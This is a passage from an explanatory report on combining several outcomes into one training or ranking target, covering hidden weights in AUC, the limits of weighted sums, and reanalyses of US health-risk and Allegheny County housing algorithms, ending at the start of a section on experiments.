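so the same prediction $f$ minimises both sides, whatever type of model produces it. Other measures of error break this link. If a case has outcomes of 0 and 10, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, label combination aims for 4. Under loss combination with absolute errors, a prediction $f$ between 0 and 10 has a total error of $0.6f + 0.4(10 - f) = 4 + 0.2f$, which is smallest at $f = 0$. The outcome with the slightly larger weight then determines the prediction completely.

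### A hidden weight on rare labels

Lukasik and colleagues find a similar effect in ranking, where it is harder to notice. Rankings are often measured by AUC ("area under the curve"). For a yes-or-no label, the AUC is the share of pairs of one "yes" case and one "no" case in which the "yes" case ranks higher, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one has 0.5.

Suppose a search engine ranks 100 documents, of which 50 are relevant and 10 are recent. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant document, but only 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of a recent and an old one. Each correctly ordered pair therefore adds 1/2,500 to the AUC for relevance or 1/900 to the AUC for recency. If developers add the two AUCs with equal weights, a recency pair counts about 2.8 times as much as a relevance pair.

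In general, the number of pairs is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive cases, so each pair has a hidden weight of $1/(\pi(1-\pi))$. This is 4 for a label with a share of 0.5 and 11.1 for one with a share of 0.1. To find the best ranking, let $\eta_k(x)$ be the probability that document $x$ has label $k$, let $a_k$ be the stated weight of that label, and let $\alpha_k = a_k/(\pi_k(1-\pi_k))$. Putting $x$ above another document $x'$ instead of below it changes the expected total by an amount proportional to

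$$\sum_k \alpha_k \big[\eta_k(x)(1-\eta_k(x')) - \eta_k(x')(1-\eta_k(x))\big] = \sum_k \alpha_k \big[\eta_k(x) - \eta_k(x')\big]$$

The products of the two probabilities cancel, so the best ranking sorts documents by $\sum_k \alpha_k\, \eta_k(x)$. This score includes the hidden weights.

If the features reveal both labels with certainty, a document that is relevant and recent scores 15.1, one that is only recent scores 11.1, one that is only relevant scores 4, and one that is neither scores 0. Documents are therefore ranked by recency, and relevance only breaks ties. Lukasik and colleagues call this "label dictatorship". In their own example, 40% of documents are relevant and 1% are less than a day old, which gives weights of 4.2 for relevance and 101 for recency. An irrelevant document published this morning would rank above a highly relevant one from last week.

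The effect is weaker when the labels are uncertain. Suppose document A is 90% likely to be relevant and 10% likely to be recent, while document B is 20% likely to be relevant. With hidden weights of 4 for relevance and 11.1 for recency, B ranks above A once its chance of being recent exceeds about 35%. With equal weights, that chance would have to exceed 80%.

The word "dictatorship" also covers a problem that has little to do with hidden weights. With two certain yes-or-no labels, only one kind of conflict is possible, so any unequal weights, even 0.51 and 0.49, settle every conflict in favour of the same label. With loss combination, a label's rarity, which the developers may never have considered, can also determine which label is favoured. Label combination with equal weights avoids this by giving both documents a grade of 1, so they tie. Lukasik and colleagues count the tie as an advantage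 because the better choice can vary from query to query, as with their questions about rust and about decks with hot tubs. But a tie doesn't indicate which document suits a given query better, and the search engine still has to show one first.

### Cancelling the hidden weight

Developers who know about the hidden weight can set each stated weight $a_k$ to $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$. This cancels the hidden weight, so the best ranking sorts by the plain sum of the probabilities. Label combination leads to the same ranking if the penalty for a misordered pair is proportional to the difference in grades. Lukasik and colleagues use this equivalence to prove that label combination with such penalties is Pareto optimal. The table gives the effective weights for four procedures, one of which standardises the labels before adding them (a yes-or-no label has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$).

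| Procedure | Effective weight, share of 0.5 | Effective weight, share of 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss combination, equal stated weights | 4 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Label combination, standardised labels | 2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Label combination, raw labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss combination, stated weights of π(1−π) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correction works in theory, so dictatorship is not a reason to reject loss combination altogether, but developers have to update the correction as label frequencies change. If the share of recent documents falls from 10% to 5% and they keep the old correction, recency has about 1.9 times the effective weight of relevance and again settles every conflict between certain labels. Standardising the labels, as in the second row, also favours the rare label, so correcting for differences in units can bring back part of the problem.

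Equal effective weights are not neutral either. Suppose a hospital adds a label for a common condition, with predicted probabilities from 10% to 90%, to a label for a rare, deadly disease, with probabilities from 0% to 5%. The common condition can change a patient's score by 0.8 and the disease by only 0.05, so the hospital would rank patients almost entirely by the common condition. Giving the rare label a higher weight would make sense. An advantage of label combination is that developers state this weight openly and it does not change when the label becomes more or less common.

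### How label combination can fail

Label combination can produce a ranking that is not Pareto optimal when training penalises all misordered pairs equally, so that putting a grade of 0 above a grade of 2 counts no more than putting a 0 above a 1. Lukasik and colleagues give an example with six documents and two independent labels. One document certainly has the first label and has a 44% chance of the second, so its expected grade is 1.44. Another has chances of 62% and 81%, for an expected grade of 1.43. The second document has the higher grade 28% of the time and the lower grade 26% of the time, so training with equal penalties ranks it first. However, when the first document has the higher grade, the gap is sometimes two points instead of one, and equal penalties don't reflect this.

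In the full example, the best ranking under uniform costs has an AUC of 0.656 on each label, but another ranking is slightly better on both, with 0.657 on one and 0.659 on the other. Making the cost proportional to the difference in grades fixes this, because the best ranking then follows the expected grade. Lukasik and colleagues also show that the flaw matters less with many labels. If the labels are independent given the features, and none is close to certain, the gap between sorting by the plain sum and the best ranking under uniform costs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ labels.

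No choice of costs helps when the labels are exact opposites. If every relevant document is old and every irrelevant one is recent, every document has a grade of 1, so there is nothing to learn from the grades. Combining labels with equal weights is therefore least informative where the outcomes conflict most.

### How large the effect is in practice

Lukasik and colleagues compared the methods on artificial and real data. They judged balance by the gap between the two AUCs. They also used the lower of the two, because a useless ranking with an AUC of 0.5 on both labels would have no gap. In one test, they trained small neural networks on 8,000 artificial cases, with one label positive in half of them. When the other label was also positive in half, the gap was 0.05 with loss combination and 0.06 with label combination. When it was positive in 90%, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.07. This fits the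 theory, but the largest gap with loss combination, 0.13, occurred at 60%, where the hidden weight is only 4% higher than at 50%. Chance or some other feature of the data probably contributed to that gap.

The two labels in the Banking data record whether a bank customer has a mortgage and whether they have a loan. Lukasik and colleagues resampled the data so that 90% of customers had a mortgage, trained linear models and averaged the results of 25 trials. The MSLR data come from web searches, with labels for clicks and relevance.

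| Training target | Banking: mortgage AUC | Banking: loan AUC | MSLR: click AUC | MSLR: relevance AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or clicks only | 0.637 | 0.523 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Loan or relevance only | 0.550 | 0.573 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Label combination | 0.616 | 0.562 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Loss combination | 0.626 | 0.555 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

On the Banking data, the lower AUC, which is for loans, is 0.562 with label combination and 0.555 with loss combination. Label combination correctly orders 7 more pairs in every 1,000 for loans but 10 fewer for mortgages, so it is better only for somebody who cares more about the weaker outcome. The margins of error are about 0.002 to 0.003, so the difference for loans is probably real, but it is small.

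On MSLR, label combination matches loss combination on clicks and scores 0.01 higher on relevance. The published figures have only two decimals and no margins of error, so they are weak evidence of a difference between the two methods. A model trained on both labels ordered documents by relevance at least as well as one trained on relevance alone, and its click AUC was 0.03 higher.

The HelpSteer data contain ratings of language-model answers from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Lukasik and colleagues counted a 4 as a "yes" and paired coherence, the most evenly split label, with each of the others. Label combination had the smaller gap in every pairing. They plotted these results without listing the numbers, so the consistent direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

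The Banking models and the networks for artificial data used a stated weight of one for both AUCs, so the results do not show whether label combination would still perform better after developers corrected the weights. The results also measure how evenly a ranking performs on the two labels rather than how well it serves the goal behind them.

### Balanced options that no weights select

Weighted sums also cannot select some Pareto-optimal options, even when developers can set the effective weights exactly as they like. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two outcomes. With weights of $w$ and $1-w$, their totals are $10w$, 4 and $10(1-w)$. At least one extreme option always totals 5 or more, so the balanced option is never selected, although it is Pareto optimal because each extreme option is worse on one outcome. Multiplying the scores gives 0, 16 and 0, and taking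 the minimum gives 0, 4 and 0, so both rules select the balanced option.

On a graph, the balanced option lies in a dent, below the straight line between the two extremes. The Pareto front, which is the set of Pareto optimal results, is non-convex when it has such a dent. As *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a straight line cannot touch the bottom of a dent. A developer could try thousands of weights, see the results jump from one extreme to the other, and wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

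Dents in the front can occur with trained models. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied linear networks with a shared layer and a separate output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can fit every task as well as possible at once, so the weights do not matter. With fewer units, improving the fit to one task can worsen the fit to another. For a layer with a single unit, Hu and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that weighted sums reach the whole front only if the signs of some tasks can be reversed so that no two tasks' best predictions are negatively correlated.

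With three tasks, reversing one task changes the sign of two correlations. A set with two negative correlations therefore passes the test, while a set with one or three fails it. In a simple model with randomly drawn tasks, the chance of passing falls extremely fast as the number of tasks grows.

Hu and colleagues then trained models to predict the torques of three robot arms from their positions, velocities and accelerations. The models had one shared unit, and the researchers tried 100,000 random sets of task weights. The results clustered where one or two tasks did well, leaving a large region of balanced trade-offs empty. Two methods designed for several objectives found solutions there. The test shows that weighted sums can miss good compromises on real data, but one shared unit for three tasks is an extreme restriction. The proofs cover only linear networks whose shared layers have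 either one unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks.

A wider network would not remove every conflict in a joint target, because the model produces a single score rather than a separate output for each task. If two outcomes require opposite rankings, one score cannot produce both.

### Whether missing the compromise matters

Hu and colleagues suggest keeping the weighted sum but training two models and choosing between them at random for each case. In the example with three options, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both outcomes. Random choice fills in the dents in the front, so weighted sums can reach every point on the new front.

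Whether this helps depends on who receives the results. A search engine that serves millions of queries may care only about average relevance and average clicks, in which case rejecting (4, 4), as the weighted sum does, is correct. But a patient needs both pain relief and a working liver, and a good average across patients doesn't ensure that. If every case has to be acceptable on both outcomes, the balanced option is valuable and a weighted sum will miss it.

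In ordinary multi-task training, the limitation often seems to matter little. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large comparisons in which weighted sums performed as well as or better than more elaborate methods. Hu and colleagues called for a theory to explain earlier results of this kind. Weighted sums may still miss some compromises despite good average accuracy, but anyone who proposes a more complicated method needs to show that it does better.

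*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) warned that finding good weights can be very hard even for experienced practitioners. *AutoScale* still describes this as a major open problem, because searching for weights usually takes many training runs, and proposes a way to find them within a single run.

*Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) shows that IMTL-G, a more elaborate method, can also settle on solutions that heavily favour one task, even in simple problems without dents. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scale of each task's gradient (the direction and size of the change that would reduce its error) affects the trade-off.

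### How far one outcome can pay for another

Choosing a rule means deciding how large a gain on one outcome makes up for a loss on another, which is a question about values. The table starts from an option that scores 4 on both outcomes. The threshold rule considers only options that score at least 3 on both, then picks the one with the highest sum.

| Rule | If one outcome falls to 3, the other must rise to | If one outcome falls to 0, the other must rise to | Choice among (10, 0), (4, 4), (0, 10) |
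|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 5 | 8 | One of the extremes |
| Product | 5.33 | No rise is enough | (4, 4) |
| Minimum | No rise is enough | No rise is enough | (4, 4) |
| Threshold | 5 | No rise is enough | (4, 4) |

Adding outcomes together fixes the rate at which one can be traded for another, whatever their levels. This is sensible when the outcomes can replace each other, as with costs in two departments of the same hospital. It is dangerous when people need some of each, because a large enough gain in one outcome can offset the total loss of another.

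When two outcomes are multiplied, the scarcer one becomes, the more of the other is needed to offset a further loss. Halving one outcome requires doubling the other to keep the same score, and no amount of the other can make up for a zero. Changing units doesn't affect the ranking, since switching from grams to kilograms divides every option's score by 1,000. But each outcome needs a meaningful zero point, and negative values cause absurd results. If developers multiply standardised scores, a case two standard deviations below average on both outcomes scores 4 and beats a case one standard deviation above average on both, which scores 1.

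For yes-or-no labels, a product gives a document with one of two labels the same score, 0, as a document with neither. Lukasik and colleagues prove that, when the labels are certain, a sum keeps every distinction that a product makes and adds others. A product therefore suits a goal that needs all the outcomes at once, while a sum is more useful when partial success has value. Some language model developers mix the two, for example by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct.

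Using the minimum as the score fully protects the weakest outcome, but improving any other outcome does not raise the score. For example, (4, 4) and (4, 9) score the same, although (4, 9) is better. In the terms of *SIMS* (2026), a paper on multi-task learning, (4, 4) would be only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on every outcome. Developers can fix this by using the sum to break ties. The outcomes must also be on a common scale, because otherwise the one with the smallest numbers always determines the result.

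The Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) rule is similar to the minimum rule but more flexible. Developers choose an ideal point, measure how far each option falls short of it on each outcome, multiply the shortfalls by weights, and select the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of (10, 10), this rule selects (4, 4) when the weight on the first outcome is between 0.375 and 0.625, and one of the extremes otherwise, so developers can reach any of the three options by changing the weights. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups* notes that this rule makes the optimisation problem harder.

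The selection also depends on the ideal point. If developers move it to (20, 10) and keep equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for (10, 0), 8 for (4, 4) and 10 for (0, 10), so the rule now selects (10, 0), an extreme. This matters in reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the best attainable result in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that pursue several objectives, uses an estimate of the ideal point that changes during training. On fronts with deep dents, a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule was the most robust of the methods tried, measured by how much of the range of trade-offs its solutions covered.

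Thresholds are easy to explain and suit outcomes with a real minimum, such as a legal safety limit. However, a tiny difference near the limit can decide which option is chosen. With a limit of 3, an option at (9, 2.9) is rejected in favour of one at (3, 3), even if the difference of 0.1 is smaller than the measurement error. The threshold gives no further protection above the limit, so a system that maximises the sum may push an outcome down to exactly 3. A limit that is too strict can leave no acceptable option.

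When outcomes are combined with a product, minimum or threshold, combining the labels before training can rank cases differently from combining the predictions afterwards, even if the model predicts the average of each outcome perfectly. Suppose documents of one type always have exactly one of two labels, each half of the time, while documents of another type have both labels 40% of the time and neither the other 60%. Multiplying the predictions gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first type and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the second. A model trained on the product of the labels would predict the chance of having both, which is 0 for the first type and 0.4 for the second, reversing the ranking. If the goal requires both outcomes in the same case, developers should multiply the labels before training, or train a model that predicts how the outcomes occur together.

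## Reanalysis of health records under different targets

Health records contain several outcomes for the same patients, so researchers can train a model on each outcome and compare which patients each model would select for help. The best-known comparison of this kind is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a healthcare algorithm that ranked healthier White patients above sicker Black ones.

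### An algorithm that predicted costs

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra primary-care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm in the study uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital that supplied the data, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th percentile.

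The sample covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. Researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms from the outside, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The gap in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality, by an estimate from earlier research. The tests are an important check because the illness count includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed.

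In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is not a forecast of what a better target would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any algorithm in advance, and brought in sick Black patients from below the cut-off but no sick White ones.

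### Why costs understated need

The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with a median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Developers who checked predicted costs against actual costs would have found little sign of bias. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from mismeasured proxies is harder to detect than other kinds.

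Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more illnesses (1.9 against 1.2). But among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

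Patients add to costs only when they receive care, and insurance does not remove every obstacle to getting it. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, jobs and childcare, which make it harder for poorer patients to see a doctor. Race can also affect care directly, through doctors' prejudices or patients' distrust. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

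Medical costs therefore contain an error that depends on race, so a joint target can help here only if it includes an outcome that depends less on access to care.

### Three single targets

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own on a random two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target, which was total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

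| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of selected patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total costs to illnesses almost doubles the share of selected patients who are Black. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models as notably similar on the three outcomes, and the first three columns vary by less than 5 percentage points, but the relative differences are larger. Patients selected by the illness model account for about 40% more of the illness than those selected by the cost model, and about a quarter less of the costs. Because the programme is supposed to help sick people, selecting sicker patients is a benefit apart from any effect on racial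 balance.

All three are single targets, so this improvement came from replacing a poor proxy rather than from combining targets. Predicting avoidable costs even gives some of the benefit of a joint target. A hospital that tossed a coin to choose between the cost model and the illness model would, on average, select patients with 14.3% of all costs, 18.5% of avoidable costs and 12.7% of illnesses. The avoidable-cost model does about as well on total costs and better on the other two measures. A joint target might do better than the coin toss, because it could favour patients who rank high on both costs and illnesses, but Obermeyer and colleagues do not report one for these patients.

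Doctors' judgment did little to make up for the choice of target. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. If patients had been selected at random within each band of the original scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance according to the researchers' test. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted illnesses in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%, and enrolling those with the most across the whole sample would have raised it to 29.2%.

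Two outcomes can also be combined by using costs to set the number of places in each band and illnesses to choose who fills them. Patients selected this way have 4.4% of all costs and 6.4% of all illnesses. Selecting by predicted illness alone does better on both, with 6.7% and 7.6%. This is probably because the simulation kept the doctors' actual enrolment rates for each band, which reserved places for patients with fairly low scores.

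### The manufacturer's combined target

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on national data for 3,695,943 patients. In these data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, features and training process but replaced future costs as the target with an index that combined health and costs. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 illnesses.

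This result is good evidence that a joint target can be much better than costs alone. It is weaker evidence that combining outcomes is itself what helps, because Obermeyer and colleagues do not report how well a target of illness alone would have performed on the national data, or what weights they used. The measure of success is also close to the new target, so a model that predicts health should reduce a gap in health at equal scores almost by design. Blood pressure or blood sugar readings would have been a more independent test.

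However, costs were kept in the target for a practical reason: the programme was partly meant to save money, and a health system with that aim might reject a ranking that ignored costs. In that case, the fair comparison is with other ways of serving both aims, including the avoidable-cost target.

### Searching for the best weights

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested joint targets on the same three outcomes, using a semi-synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had built to closely imitate the confidential records. They fitted a linear regression to each outcome and selected the 3% of patients with the highest predictions. As in the original study, the choice of outcome changed the share of costs or illnesses those patients accounted for by less than 5 percentage points, but changed the Black share of selected patients by more than 10.

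Watson-Daniels and colleagues then searched for the weighted combination of the three predictions that selected the most Black patients. (With linear regression, combining the predictions is equivalent to combining the labels.) The resulting weights were 0.05 for total costs, 0 for avoidable costs and 0.95 for illnesses. On separate test data, the joint model captured a reasonable share of each outcome and selected a high proportion of Black patients. The researchers call this a "best of both worlds" solution, because a hospital would have separate forecasts for its budget as well as a more equitable ranking.

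With these weights, though, the joint target is almost the same as the illness target. If the predictions are standardised, one standard deviation in predicted costs adds only as much to the joint score as about 0.05 standard deviations in predicted illnesses. Unless the two predictions are negatively correlated, the joint score and the illness score have a correlation above 0.998. If both predictions were normally distributed, swapping one score for the other would change at most about 5% of the patients in the top 3%. Medical costs are skewed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that nearly all of the gain over the cost model comes from predicting illness instead of cost.

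A small advantage over the illness model would not prove much either. The search includes each single-outcome target as a special case, with a weight of 1 on that outcome and 0 on the others, so the joint target can't do worse than the best single-outcome target on the data used for the search.

The search also maximised the Black share of selected patients, which is not the same as health need. If costs had overstated the needs of Black patients, the same search would have favoured costs. The weights are easier to defend here because there is separate evidence that costs understate those needs.

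Watson-Daniels and colleagues also constructed an artificial case in which joining outcomes clearly helps. The group they wanted to select was concentrated in middle age, while one outcome favoured the young and the other could favour the old. In a simplified version with invented numbers, one model gives young, middle-aged and old patients scores of 10, 8 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 8 and 10. Middle-aged patients come second under each model, but averaging the scores with equal weights gives them 8 and the others 5. Joining can therefore help when the separate targets err in opposite directions, because the errors offset each other. The hospital data show little sign of this, since the search put nearly all the weight on one outcome.

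### Patients whose selection depends on the weights

Two sets of weights that look equally reasonable can lead to different decisions about the same patient. Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure how often this happens with what they call multi-target ambiguity. They consider every possible set of weights, including those that put all the weight on one outcome, and count a patient as ambiguous if some sets would select the patient and others would not. In the health data, nearly 5% of patients were ambiguous.

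For comparison, Watson-Daniels and colleagues kept a single target and considered every linear model with close to the lowest possible error. The ambiguity was slightly above 2% for total costs and just above 1% for illnesses. They conclude that changing the target can change many more decisions than switching between good models of one target.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the figures are not strictly comparable. The paper defines the single-target figures as shares of the selected patients who could lose their place, while the multi-target figure is a share of all patients and also counts those who could gain one. The range of weights is also very wide. A hospital that had already rejected total costs as a target would have fewer weights to consider, and so probably less ambiguity.

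Patients are stable if every set of weights leads to the same decision about them. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10%, more than half of the selected patients were stable. To identify stable patients, they use an optimisation program to find the best and worst rank that each patient could have under any weights, because checking the ranking on each outcome is not enough. Suppose a programme has two places, and three patients score (20, 7), (8, 8) and (7, 20) on two outcomes. The patient with (8, 8) comes second on each outcome and would get a place under either. With equal weights, however, this patient scores 8 and the others 13.5, so the patient would not get a place.

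A hospital can truthfully tell a stable patient that no other weights would have changed the decision, but the decision may still be wrong. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have low costs, few hospital visits and few diagnoses, so every set of weights would reject them, however ill they are. Stability also depends on which outcomes are included, so adding another could change the decision.

### The Allegheny housing tool

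Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, added an outcome to the tool it uses to rank homeless people for housing. The county introduced the tool in August 2020 because it didn't have enough housing for everyone who qualified. In 2019, about 800 units became available for more than 2,000 eligible households, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

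Each of the original tool's three models (for jail, mental health care and emergency visits) produces a score from 1 to 20, as Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*. The county groups these scores into bins, adds them up and converts the total into a final score from 1 to 10. An earlier version, which Eticas (2020) reviewed, had a fourth outcome, contact with substance-use services. Such contact is hard to interpret as a harm because it can mean someone is getting help.

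Cheng and colleagues studied the tool in use through 6,542 assessments of single adults from 2018 to early 2022. One of them, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the tool's development. The tool replaced an interview questionnaire that gave White clients higher average risk scores than Black clients. Under the new tool, the two groups had similar scores, and decisions about housing services followed the scores more closely. But the gap in enrolment did not shrink. The share of assessments that led to enrolment with a housing provider rose from 17.6% to 23.3% for White clients and from 14.5% to 19.5% for Black clients.

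Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to eligibility rules and partly to a backup questionnaire for clients with too little data. Staff used the questionnaire about twice as often for White clients, and those clients were more likely to be enrolled afterwards. The joint score was only one step in the process, and making it more even across groups did not make the results more even.

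The three outcomes also left out future homelessness, even though the tool's purpose is to allocate housing. *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the methodology report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, gives the original tool an AUC of 0.54 for this outcome, barely better than random. The updated tool also predicts whether a person will use a shelter or have contact with street outreach in the next twelve months. This prediction makes up half of the score, and each of the original outcomes makes up one sixth. The county added it because of evidence that these housing programmes almost eliminate the risk of future homelessness. The table gives the AUC of each score for each outcome.

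| Score | Mental health inpatient care | Four or more emergency visits | Jail booking | Homelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health model alone | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Emergency visits model alone | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Jail model alone | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Homelessness model alone | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Original tool, three outcomes | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
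| Updated tool, four outcomes | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The case for combining outcomes is stronger here than in the hospital data. The updated tool's AUC is 0.03 lower than the homelessness model's for homelessness, but 0.11 to 0.16 higher for the other outcomes. Its lowest AUC is 0.66, while every single-outcome model has at least one AUC of 0.63 or less. No single outcome in the table is a good substitute for the rest, whereas in the hospital data the illness target predicted all the outcomes reasonably well.

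It is harder to tell how much the added outcome improved on the original tool, because the county also roughly doubled the training data. The new models for the three original outcomes predict homelessness with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 for the original tool, so more recent data might have produced part of the improvement without a fourth outcome. The county does not report results for a retrained three-outcome tool or for other weights.

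The fourth outcome also changed who has priority. In the data, men had a 38% risk of homelessness within a year, compared with 26% for women. The share of women fell from 30% to 23% among single people with the highest score, and from 83% to 71% among families with scores in the priority range. The drop of 12 percentage points among families is hard to reconcile with the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' conclusion that the update does not substantially shift the allocation of resources.

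The score still omits some harms, including domestic violence. The county reserves separate beds for victims of domestic violence, so it can account for this important outcome without deciding how to weigh it against emergency visits.

The measurement of all four outcomes in the score depends on contact with public services. The county can observe the two medical outcomes only for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes, and it counts people as homeless only if they use a shelter or meet an outreach worker. Somebody who sleeps in a car and avoids hospitals may appear low-risk on every outcome.

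### What past records cannot show

Old records can show whom a new target would select, but not whether those people would end up healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues point out how much depends on health systems' assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. A patient with six advanced illnesses might gain less from a nurse's help than one with three illnesses that are just getting out of control. If so, the illness target would select sicker patients but might prevent fewer hospital stays. Researchers cannot test this with the records, because most of the patients a new target would add were never in the programme.

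Allegheny County had a related problem when it retrained its tool. If housing keeps high-risk people out of jail and hospital, a model trained on their records could underestimate the risk of similar people. The county therefore trained the models only on people who had not been assigned housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled the people who had. This method estimates a person's risk without housing, but not how much housing would reduce that risk, which is what matters for deciding who should get it.

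Goodhart's law also applies to a new target. If a hospital gives places to patients with the most illnesses, doctors have a reason to record more diagnoses for patients they want to help.

The county tested its updated tool on people assessed between March and May 2025. Within two weeks, 19.0% of those with the highest score had used a shelter or met an outreach worker, compared with 15.2% of those with the original tool's highest score and 8.3% of everyone assessed. The predictions therefore held up on new cases, though the test covered only a short period and came before the August 2025 update. To find out whether a new target improves people's lives, a hospital or county would have to use it to rank some people, preferably chosen at random, and compare their later health with that of people ranked under the old target.

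## Randomised experiments on social programmes and online platforms

When researchers randomly assign people to a programme or to one version of a website, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in later outcomes to the programme or version. If they record both an early proxy and the later outcome, they can check whether the proxy would have led to the right decision. Decision-makers often cannot wait for the later outcome. A ministry has to set class sizes long before the pupils start work, and a company that tests a new design for two weeks wants to know whether people will still use the site next year. Both could combine several early measures to forecast the later outcome, and a few experiments have run long enough to test such forecasts.

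### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines experimental and observational records. Both contain people's early outcomes, called surrogates. Only the experimental records include who received the treatment, and only the observational records, which cover other people, include the long-term outcome.

The researchers first use the observational records to fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the surrogates and from background facts such as age. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate the index for everybody in the experiment, and subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's average. With a linear model, the result is

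$$\hat\tau = \sum_{k} \gamma_k\, \Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the effect of the treatment on surrogate $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that surrogate's weight in the prediction. Suppose, with invented figures, that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2 points. In older records, each extra point in maths is associated with $100 more in yearly earnings at age 30, and each extra point in reading with $150 more. The estimated effect on earnings is 4 × 100 + 2 × 150 = $700 a year.

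The weights come from data, so nobody has to judge how much reading matters compared with maths. This removes a difficulty that most joint targets have, but only if somebody has recorded the long-term outcome and that outcome is what people care about. A school that values more than its pupils' future earnings still has to choose weights.

The estimate also depends on two strong assumptions. The first, surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice formulated in 1989, requires that among people with the same surrogates and background, knowing who received the treatment does not help predict the long-term outcome. In the example, pupils from small and large classes who have the same test scores must later earn the same on average. The second, comparability, requires that the same surrogates and background predict the same long-term outcome in both sets of records.

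### A job-training programme in California

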